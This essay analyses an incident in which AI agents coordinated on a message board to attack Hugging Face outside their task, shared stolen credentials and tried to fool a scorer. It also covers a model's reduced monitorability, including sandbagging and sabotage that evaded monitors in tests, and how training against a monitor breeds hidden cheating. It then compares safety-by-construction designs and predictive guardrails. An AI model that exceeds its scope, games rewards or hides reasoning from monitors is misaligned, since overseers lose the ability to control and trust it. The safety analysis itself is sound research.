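The amount of reasoning is also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The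 reviewer that Herd proposes could have the same weakness if it is a copy of the model it reviews.

Cotra worries that people will learn less from the next incident. These agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool people. She also feels that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. That is a personal judgement, with no agreed scale for checking it.

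### Better behaved but harder to monitor

Current models often behave well, especially with the software that surrounds them in commercial products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, which would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

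A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when many agents run together. If 10% of 10,000 agents would attack an outside system without the extra software, ten would still do so with it, and even one can share what it finds with the others. In July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part.

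OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also stayed within the limits of its task better and was more resistant to instructions hidden in web pages.

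But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors catching it. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

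Each of these results makes the other harder to interpret. The number of flags depends on both how often an agent misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. The comparison is more reliable if the flags are based on what the agents did rather than what they wrote, and OpenAI's other tests also point to real improvement. But as reasoning becomes less informative, a drop in flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

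OpenAI released Astra but monitored all external use in which the model operates tools. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had reported progress in this area with Astra. Improvement in one version evidently doesn't guarantee that the next will behave as well, even if they are closely related. The decision also shows that a developer can find such a problem before release and act on it.

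### How training can make reasoning less readable

Reinforcement learning can change an agent's reasoning without anyone intending it. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing in training pushes the model to keep its reasoning clear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example, mixed languages in its reasoning. The agents in the July incident wrote in a clipped style, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

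Developers can make the problem worse by punishing bad thoughts. Suppose a coding agent can work honestly for a reward of 1, or cheat for a reward of 2. It usually mentions cheating in its reasoning, but occasionally cheats without mentioning it. A monitor reads the reasoning and subtracts 3 from the reward whenever it finds cheating there. The formula for training with a KL penalty, with β = 0.2, gives these shares:

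| Behaviour | Before training | After training without the monitor | After training with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 99% | 40% | 87% |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 0.9% | 54% | Almost 0% |
| Cheating that the reasoning leaves out | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

The monitor reduces cheating from 60% of attempts to 13%. But it can't detect any of the cheating that remains, and such undetectable cheating is more than twice as common as in training without the monitor. A developer who looked only at the agent's reasoning would conclude that it had stopped cheating.

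Not all training on reasoning has this effect. One commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the danger comes from rewarding task success and punishing visible cheating at the same time. A separate training stage that rewarded only clear writing would not create this incentive to hide anything. The commenter had not worked out all the details, and the idea needs testing.

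### Reasoning without words

A change of architecture could remove much of the written reasoning altogether. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that part of Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, or a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A looped transformer can instead send its internal activity h through the same block of layers f several times before it writes anything:

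hᵢ₊₁ = f(hᵢ).

If a network has 60 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times, it does the equivalent of 120 layers of computation for each token. It can therefore do more of its reasoning without writing it out as text.

The internal activity can also carry far more information than a token can. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits. If the block passes on 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can carry up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. None of that has to correspond to anything a person could read.

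Developers have a strong reason to use the method anyway. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, so it would limit what other systems could learn from a language model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. OpenAI's safety overview does not attribute Astra's lower monitorability to the looping, so the looping may not be the cause. Several critics worry more about later systems than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

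A successor could therefore keep the language model and still lose the advantage of readable reasoning. That advantage depends on the model having to do its difficult thinking in text, and on developers not training it to leave things out. A successor could start from a language model's weights, keep its knowledge and faults, and plan in a form that nobody can read. Handing the planning to a JEPA would raise a similar difficulty, because people would need something else to translate its abstract representations.

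### Language model, training or software

The July incident, which is often used as evidence about language models, can't show how much of the failure they caused. Reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing. The surrounding software gave isolated agents a way to communicate, the tests included tasks that no model could solve, and staff didn't stop the agents when the first warnings came. The language model supplied the knowledge of computers that made the attack possible, and perhaps some of the human habits, such as pressing other agents to honour a commitment.

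We can't simply divide the blame between these causes. Suppose that 10% of agents attack when they have both heavy reinforcement learning and weak surrounding software, and that fixing either one reduces this to 0.1%. Fixing the software alone would then prevent 99% of the attacks, and so would fixing the training alone, so the two shares add up to 198%.

OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction by changing the instructions and software, without changing the weights. Engineers can therefore prevent much of this behaviour from outside the model, which supports part of LeCun's view. But the tendency remains in the weights and could reappear wherever the software is weaker, so the reduction isn't evidence that the model itself is safe.

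Outside investigators couldn't run the comparisons that would have shown more about why the behaviour arose. METR had called for investigations into how training and deployment conditions produce the motives behind such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators couldn't run it again with one condition changed.

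The language model's share is especially difficult to isolate. Researchers can test an agent with different software, or compare versions from before and after reinforcement learning. They can't usefully remove the pretrained language model, because a network with random weights would never solve an ExploitGym task or work out how to cheat at one. The best available test would be to give models with different pretraining the same reinforcement learning and software, and compare how often they misbehave. Astra's improvement isn't such a test, because OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning.

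## Designs that aim at safety by construction, and where a language model enters them

After the July incident, OpenAI made its agents much less likely to attack outside systems by changing the software around them. Advocates of safety by construction want to settle such safety questions before anyone trains the system. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a group of researchers led by David Dalrymple have each proposed such a design. Byrnes also studies how to make his brain-like agent safe, though he doesn't urge anyone to build it. Someone must supply part of each design with knowledge of what harms people, and a language model is an easy source of that knowledge.

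### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described a system that plans every action. A perception module summarises the present state of the world. The system then uses its world model to find the actions with the lowest total cost,

C = T(sₙ) + Σ G(sₜ).

The task cost T measures how far the final state sₙ is from the goal. The guardrail cost G measures danger and is summed over every predicted state, so passing through danger raises a plan's cost even if the final state is safe. LeCun calls the guardrail terms "immutable". Engineers already use this planning method, called model predictive control, to run machinery.

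The world is only partly predictable, so the world model can generate several possible outcomes, and the planner can minimise either the average or the worst-case cost across them. For long tasks, LeCun stacks several planners. On a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level might plan to reach the airport and catch a flight. Reaching the airport becomes the goal for a lower level, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrail costs apply at every level.

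He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted result, to correct the world model or the part that estimates future costs. A system built this way would get much less of the training that rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

LeCun wants a new design because he thinks further training can't make a language model reliable. He argues that if each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be correct 0.7% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, whereas current models often correct their own mistakes. This makes it a weak argument against language models, though the case for checking a whole plan before acting doesn't depend on it.

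His diagram has no language model in the planner, but one could help build the guardrail. The guardrail has to detect danger in the world model's abstract representation, which is a long list of numbers, and nobody can write by hand a formula over those numbers that means "a child is about to be cut". A developer could train a network to recognise it from labelled examples, and a language model that can view images would supply millions of labels cheaply. VL-JEPA already uses a text encoder derived from a language model to connect video with meaning.

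### A robot clears the table

LeCun often points out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go, while no robot can. Suppose a robot built to his design has two plans for the job. In the fast plan, it carries everything past a small child in one trip, with the carving knives on top of the pile. In the slow plan, it makes several trips and moves the knives separately. A language model estimates the guardrail costs and underrates the danger of the knives.

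| Plan | Task cost | True guardrail cost | True total | Estimated guardrail cost | Total the planner uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the true costs, the slow plan has the lower total, 3 against 11. With the estimates, the fast plan has the lower total, 2 against 3. The robot can't remove or ignore its built-in guardrail, and it has minimised the total cost as its designers intended, but the guardrail's content comes from the language model.

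The designers could multiply the guardrail cost by a weight w. If the language model's estimate for the fast plan is g, the planner picks that plan only when 1 + wg < 3, which means g < 2/w. Raising w from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold from 2 to 0.2, so the robot would choose the slow plan even though the language model underestimated the danger tenfold.

But if the language model doesn't detect the knives and estimates a cost of zero, no weight will help. A heavy weight also magnifies false alarms. If the language model wrongly gave the slow plan a guardrail cost of 1 as well, that plan's total would rise to 13, and the robot might leave the table uncleared.

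### Byrnes's reward function

Byrnes's brain-like agent would learn its own world model and make its own plans, but its programmers would write its reward function. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes this function as a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they want. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function in people. They make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he traces even compassion and a desire for justice to them.

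If programmers put the wrong code in the slot, Byrnes expects an agent that is "callously indifferent to human welfare". He says nobody knows what the right code is. He also doesn't expect an agent to develop good motives just by becoming more intelligent. He points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, the program would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

Language models seem to avoid this problem because they usually follow instructions sensibly. A coding agent asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will seldom do it by deleting all the code. Byrnes thinks this good sense comes from imitating people, and that an agent that looks for whatever earns reward won't have it. Such an agent is useful because it finds solutions its programmers wouldn't have thought of, but the same search can also find loopholes.

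He keeps language models out of the agent, but the slot accepts any program, including one that sends a recording of the agent's behaviour to a language model and returns a score. Programmers who can't define compassion might be tempted to use a language model to recognise it. In the dining room, if the reward is the negative of the estimated total cost, the fast plan earns −2 and the slow one −3, so with practice the agent will learn to prefer the fast plan. The agent would also keep finding behaviour that the language model overrates, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

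This mistake is harder to repair than the same mistake in LeCun's planner, where correcting the guardrail cost changes the robot's next decision. Byrnes's agent would have to unlearn the preferences it had acquired before its behavior changed.

Inspecting those preferences would be difficult too. Byrnes expects the agent's world model to have millions of unlabelled entries that change as it learns. A company that kept pausing the agent to study them might lose out to a less careful competitor. Designers therefore have the most control over the reward function and the training environment, and they would give up much of that control if they used a language model as the reward function.

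### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Bengio, proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

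The guarantee can be a limit on probability. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm according to the world model M is at most ε:

P_M(harm) ≤ ε.

If the world model and the real world W never differ by more than δ about the probability of any event, then

P_W(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

A proof might establish that ε is one in a million. But if δ is 1%, the system's actual chance of causing harm could still be just over 1%. A better proof can reduce ε, but designers need evidence about the world to reduce δ.

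Language models could help with all three parts. Using one to search for the proof, as AlphaProof does, would be safe because the verifier would reject a false proof. But the verifier can't catch errors in the world model or the specification, because it takes both as given. If a language model writes the description of the dining room and leaves out the child, the verifier may correctly certify that the fast plan hurts nobody in that description.

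### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build an AI that isn't an agent. Its core, the *Predictor*, estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) attributes much of the danger in today's systems to the way developers train them. Training a system to imitate people can teach it human drives, and rewarding it for winning their approval can teach it to flatter or deceive.

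LawZero makes two main changes. First, the training data distinguishes "someone claimed that X" from "X". If a character in a story says that a machine must never let people switch it off, the Predictor should learn that someone wrote this and try to explain why, without adopting the goal. Second, training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If publishing a forecast that a bank will fail would start a run on the bank, a system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make that forecast. LawZero's training would provide no such incentive.

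The Predictor should also keep several explanations in mind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team, describes training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which weights each theory by how plausible it is given the data:

P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | theory) P(theory | data).

If a theory with 90% of the weight predicts that the robot's fast plan is harmless, and one with 10% gives it a 50% chance of injuring someone, the weighted probability of injury is 5%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the plan, but a system that used only the theory with the most weight would allow it.

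Bengio's team proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare among the networks that training might start from, and training doesn't directly encourage them.

How reassuring this is depends on where training starts, because a single learned tendency in the starting network could cause many errors at once. A network with random weights has no learned tendencies, but a pretrained language model has learned to continue all kinds of text, including text by people who play down harm to get what they want. The proof might still hold if training starts from a language model, but someone would have to show that coordinated errors are rare there too.

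At LawZero's launch, Bengio said it would use open-source AI models to train its system, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The plan may have changed since, and "train" could mean starting from a language model's weights, using the model as a teacher, or both. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Sam Ramadori, who helps run LawZero, described a model whose core is "designed differently to current large language models". Such a model could still use a language model in either way, since VL-JEPA also has a new design and started partly from Llama's weights.

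LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the Predictor is never trained to act in the world or converse. Taken literally, this rules out starting from a finished chatbot, but not from a pretrained model without post-training. A language model would also be an obvious tool for sorting a vast corpus into claims and facts, but if it labelled a common falsehood as a fact, the Predictor would learn from that label.

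In LawZero's design, separate code that people can audit handles actions such as searching the web, and a guardrail withholds risky answers. Bengio also wants to use the Predictor to monitor other companies' agents, and he thinks it must be at least as intelligent as those agents. The proof covers dangers that arise within the Predictor but doesn't prevent someone from using the Predictor inside an agent. A company could therefore combine an honest Predictor with an agent that runs on an ordinary language model, and that agent would keep its own unsafe tendencies.

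| Design | What its designers specify | Where a language model could enter | How the fast plan could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven AI | Task and guardrail costs | Labelling danger or estimating its cost | The guardrail cost is too low |
| Brain-like agent | Reward function | Scoring behaviour | The agent learns to prefer the plan |
| Guaranteed safe AI | World model, specification and verifier | Writing the world model or specification | The world model leaves out the child |
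| Scientist AI | Training data and objective | Starting weights or labelling the data | The Predictor underestimates the risk |

### World models written by language models

Guaranteed safe AI needs a mathematical model of every situation it covers, and writing them all by hand would take far too long. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write them. Five language models received written descriptions of situations and had to produce a formal model of each, listing the people or machines involved, the possible states, the actions available, the probability of each result and what each participant could observe.

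The clearest test used nine simple games for which the researchers had written reference models. Each language model tried each game three times, for 135 attempts in total. The result ran and was internally consistent in 134 attempts, but it matched the reference exactly in only 28.

Djaffal and colleagues also scored partial matches. *Coverage* is the share of the reference that a model reproduced, and *precision* is the share of the model's own structure that the reference supports. They combined the two as

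F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision),

which is 1 for a perfect match. A model that reproduced half the reference but filled three-quarters of its own structure with unsupported material would score 0.33. The average was 0.366, and half the models scored below about 0.18.

In the games, the language models mostly made the mistake of adding things. One bidding game allowed two levels of bid, and its instructions ruled out inventing others. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 used four levels and produced a world model with 101 states. Opus 5 matched the reference exactly in only 1 of 27 attempts, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B did so in 9. So a more capable language model doesn't necessarily write a more faithful world model, at least by this measure.

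In more realistic situations, four of the five language models had the opposite fault and left out much of what the researchers expected. This error is more worrying for a safety check, because the check can't detect harm to someone missing from the model it uses. The researchers also found that changing only the country named in a description changed the structure of the model that the language model built. In one workplace case, Llama's model had 8 states when the setting was India and 16 when it was the United States. An automated checklist of important elements barely registered such changes, so a developer who relied on it would have missed them.

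Exact matching is a harsh standard, because two people can describe the same game correctly in different detail. The researchers wrote the references themselves, compared only the first three moves of each game, and didn't measure whether the differences led to worse plans. Some of the 106 inexact models might work well. But when a language model made three attempts at a game with identical instructions, all three matched the reference in only 4 of 45 cases. A developer would need a way to tell which version to trust, beyond checking that it runs.

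### Guardrails that predict consequences

LeCun's planner and LawZero's guardrail both depend on predicting harm before an action takes place. Several groups have added guardrails of this kind to language-model agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without a predictor. In the second, it could ask a language model to predict the result of an action, but was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, the predictor checked each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any action the predictor blocked.

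The researchers tested four acting models on office-style computer work and simulated household jobs. For the computer work, they scored how well an agent stayed within limits on tools, data and information sharing. For the household jobs, they measured the share of attempts that finished the job and were confirmed as safe. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Acting model | Computer work: no predictor / optional / compulsory | Household jobs: no predictor / optional / compulsory |
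|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Compulsory checks improved safety on computer work for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. But three of the four models completed less work, and the checks used about six times as many tokens. In the household jobs, compulsory checks helped only Gemini. Optional predictions made little consistent difference anywhere. On computer work, agents that asked for a prediction usually changed their action, but the new action was seldom safer.

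Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately, using records of what agents had done. Several predictors missed many more dangers when they had to predict further ahead, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all 5 risky ones.

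They also replaced the predictions with bad ones to see whether the agents used the content. When Qwen did computer work, irrelevant text gave a safety score 3.5 points higher than real predictions did, but a completion score 10.5 points lower. Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so some of a guardrail's apparent benefit may come from obstructing the agent. Developers should always compare a guardrail with one that gives meaningless answers.

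Even accurate information about the next step didn't solve the problem. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result, Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with the language model's predictions. An action can be harmless in itself and still lead to harm several steps later.

These results are evidence against the assumption that any forecast of consequences makes an agent safer. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's design, because the predictors were language models and, in the main comparison, each agent used the same model to act and to predict. The trade-off between safety and completed work remained when Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen a different language model as its predictor. But they didn't test a world model trained on real experience, which reduced false predictions in HYBRID-WM, or a planner that compares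 the total costs of many plans.

### Learning a guardrail without a language model

Supporters of a fresh start could reply that a guardrail doesn't need a language model at all, because it can learn from what actually goes wrong. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, provide some evidence for this from a simple driving simulator. They define the safety of a state z by

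V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ],

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road, and becomes negative in a crash. V is the smallest margin the car would have at any time if it drove as safely as possible from now on. A car two metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but if it can no longer turn in time, V is already negative. A guardrail should therefore intervene while V is still positive, and steer the car to safety instead of merely refusing to act.

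One guardrail used no language and was trained by reinforcement learning on the car's exact position and direction. When it drove the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 85.2% of runs. The main system, ReGuard, learned from the same kind of outcomes but started from Llama-3.2-1B and read a written description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The language model wasn't necessary in this small world, and the guardrail without it did better, though it also had more exact information.

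Two other controllers in the experiment also read text, but learned from a separate system's judgement of each action. The one that learned from the language-free guardrail succeeded in 81.9% of runs, and the one that learned from a language model's judgements succeeded in 44.4%. The source of the training signal mattered far more here than whether the controller read text. A developer might therefore do better to keep a language model's weights and replace the language model as judge than the reverse.

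However, ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions after which its own attempt to recover would fail, so it sometimes let the car get into situations it couldn't recover from.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail for agents that use software tools. Such an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link. Each step can look routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard keeps a compact running summary of the agent's actions, predicts how the next action would change it, and estimates the immediate danger and the danger building up over time. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds for a guardrail that uses a language model to reason about the future.

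On tasks similar to its training data, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On three other sets of tasks, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting its thresholds with examples from each new setting.

The new part of DreamGuard that predicts danger can't process text directly, so a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B first converts the agent's instructions, actions and observations into lists of numbers. If Qwen produces nearly the same numbers for a safe command and a dangerous one, the rest of DreamGuard will have trouble telling them apart. A language model also generated the first labels for dangerous steps, and two people then reviewed those labels.

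The reply is therefore right about some guardrails. A developer can train a guardrail without a language model when sensors can measure the danger and a simulator can produce many crashes to learn from. Pandya and colleagues needed both, along with a definition of failure that could be written as a formula, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. A robot that clears tables could learn in the same way to keep knives away from people. Learning not to read a letter lying on the table would be much harder, because no sensor detects a breach of privacy.

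Byrnes's work suggests a more ambitious version of the reply. If he is right that simple circuits in the brain give rise to compassion, a reward function that makes an agent care about people is possible without a language model, since evolution produced one without written text. But many evolutionary psychologists reject his account of how the brain learns, and even if it is correct, nobody yet understands those circuits well enough to copy them.

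### What designers can still decide

Designers can choose the form of the objective, even if a language model supplies some of its content. They can set the weight on danger, make the system plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average, or ban any plan above a fixed level of risk. In the dining room example, a ban on plans with an estimated guardrail cost above 0.5 would stop the fast plan despite the language model's error. These choices protect people when the language model underrates a danger, but not when it misses the danger altogether.

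Permissions can help in that case too, because they don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. If the robot's controller won't let it carry a knife in the same load as anything else, the robot can't carry out the fast plan, even if the language model approves it. Similarly, OpenAI's agents couldn't have used the software server as a message board if they had only been able to read from it. But permissions also block harmless actions. The same rule would stop the robot from carrying a butter knife on a plate through an empty room, and an agent with very few permissions may be too limited to be worth using.

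Designers can also add an independent check that is unlikely to make the same errors as the language model. For the robot, a depth camera and a small network trained on simulated collisions might give the fast plan a guardrail cost of 9 when the language model gives it 1. A planner that used the higher figure would get a total of 10 and choose the slow plan. Before relying on this check, developers can test both systems on the same dangerous plans and count how many both miss.

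Finally, designers can choose which job the language model does. It could interpret the request to clear the table and propose both plans, while the camera and the collision network score them. The planner wouldn't depend on the language model to notice the knives. But the language model would still have to judge some things, such as whether the family would mind if the robot threw away a half-finished drawing found under a plate. In cases like this, the designers could make the robot leave the item where it is and ask.
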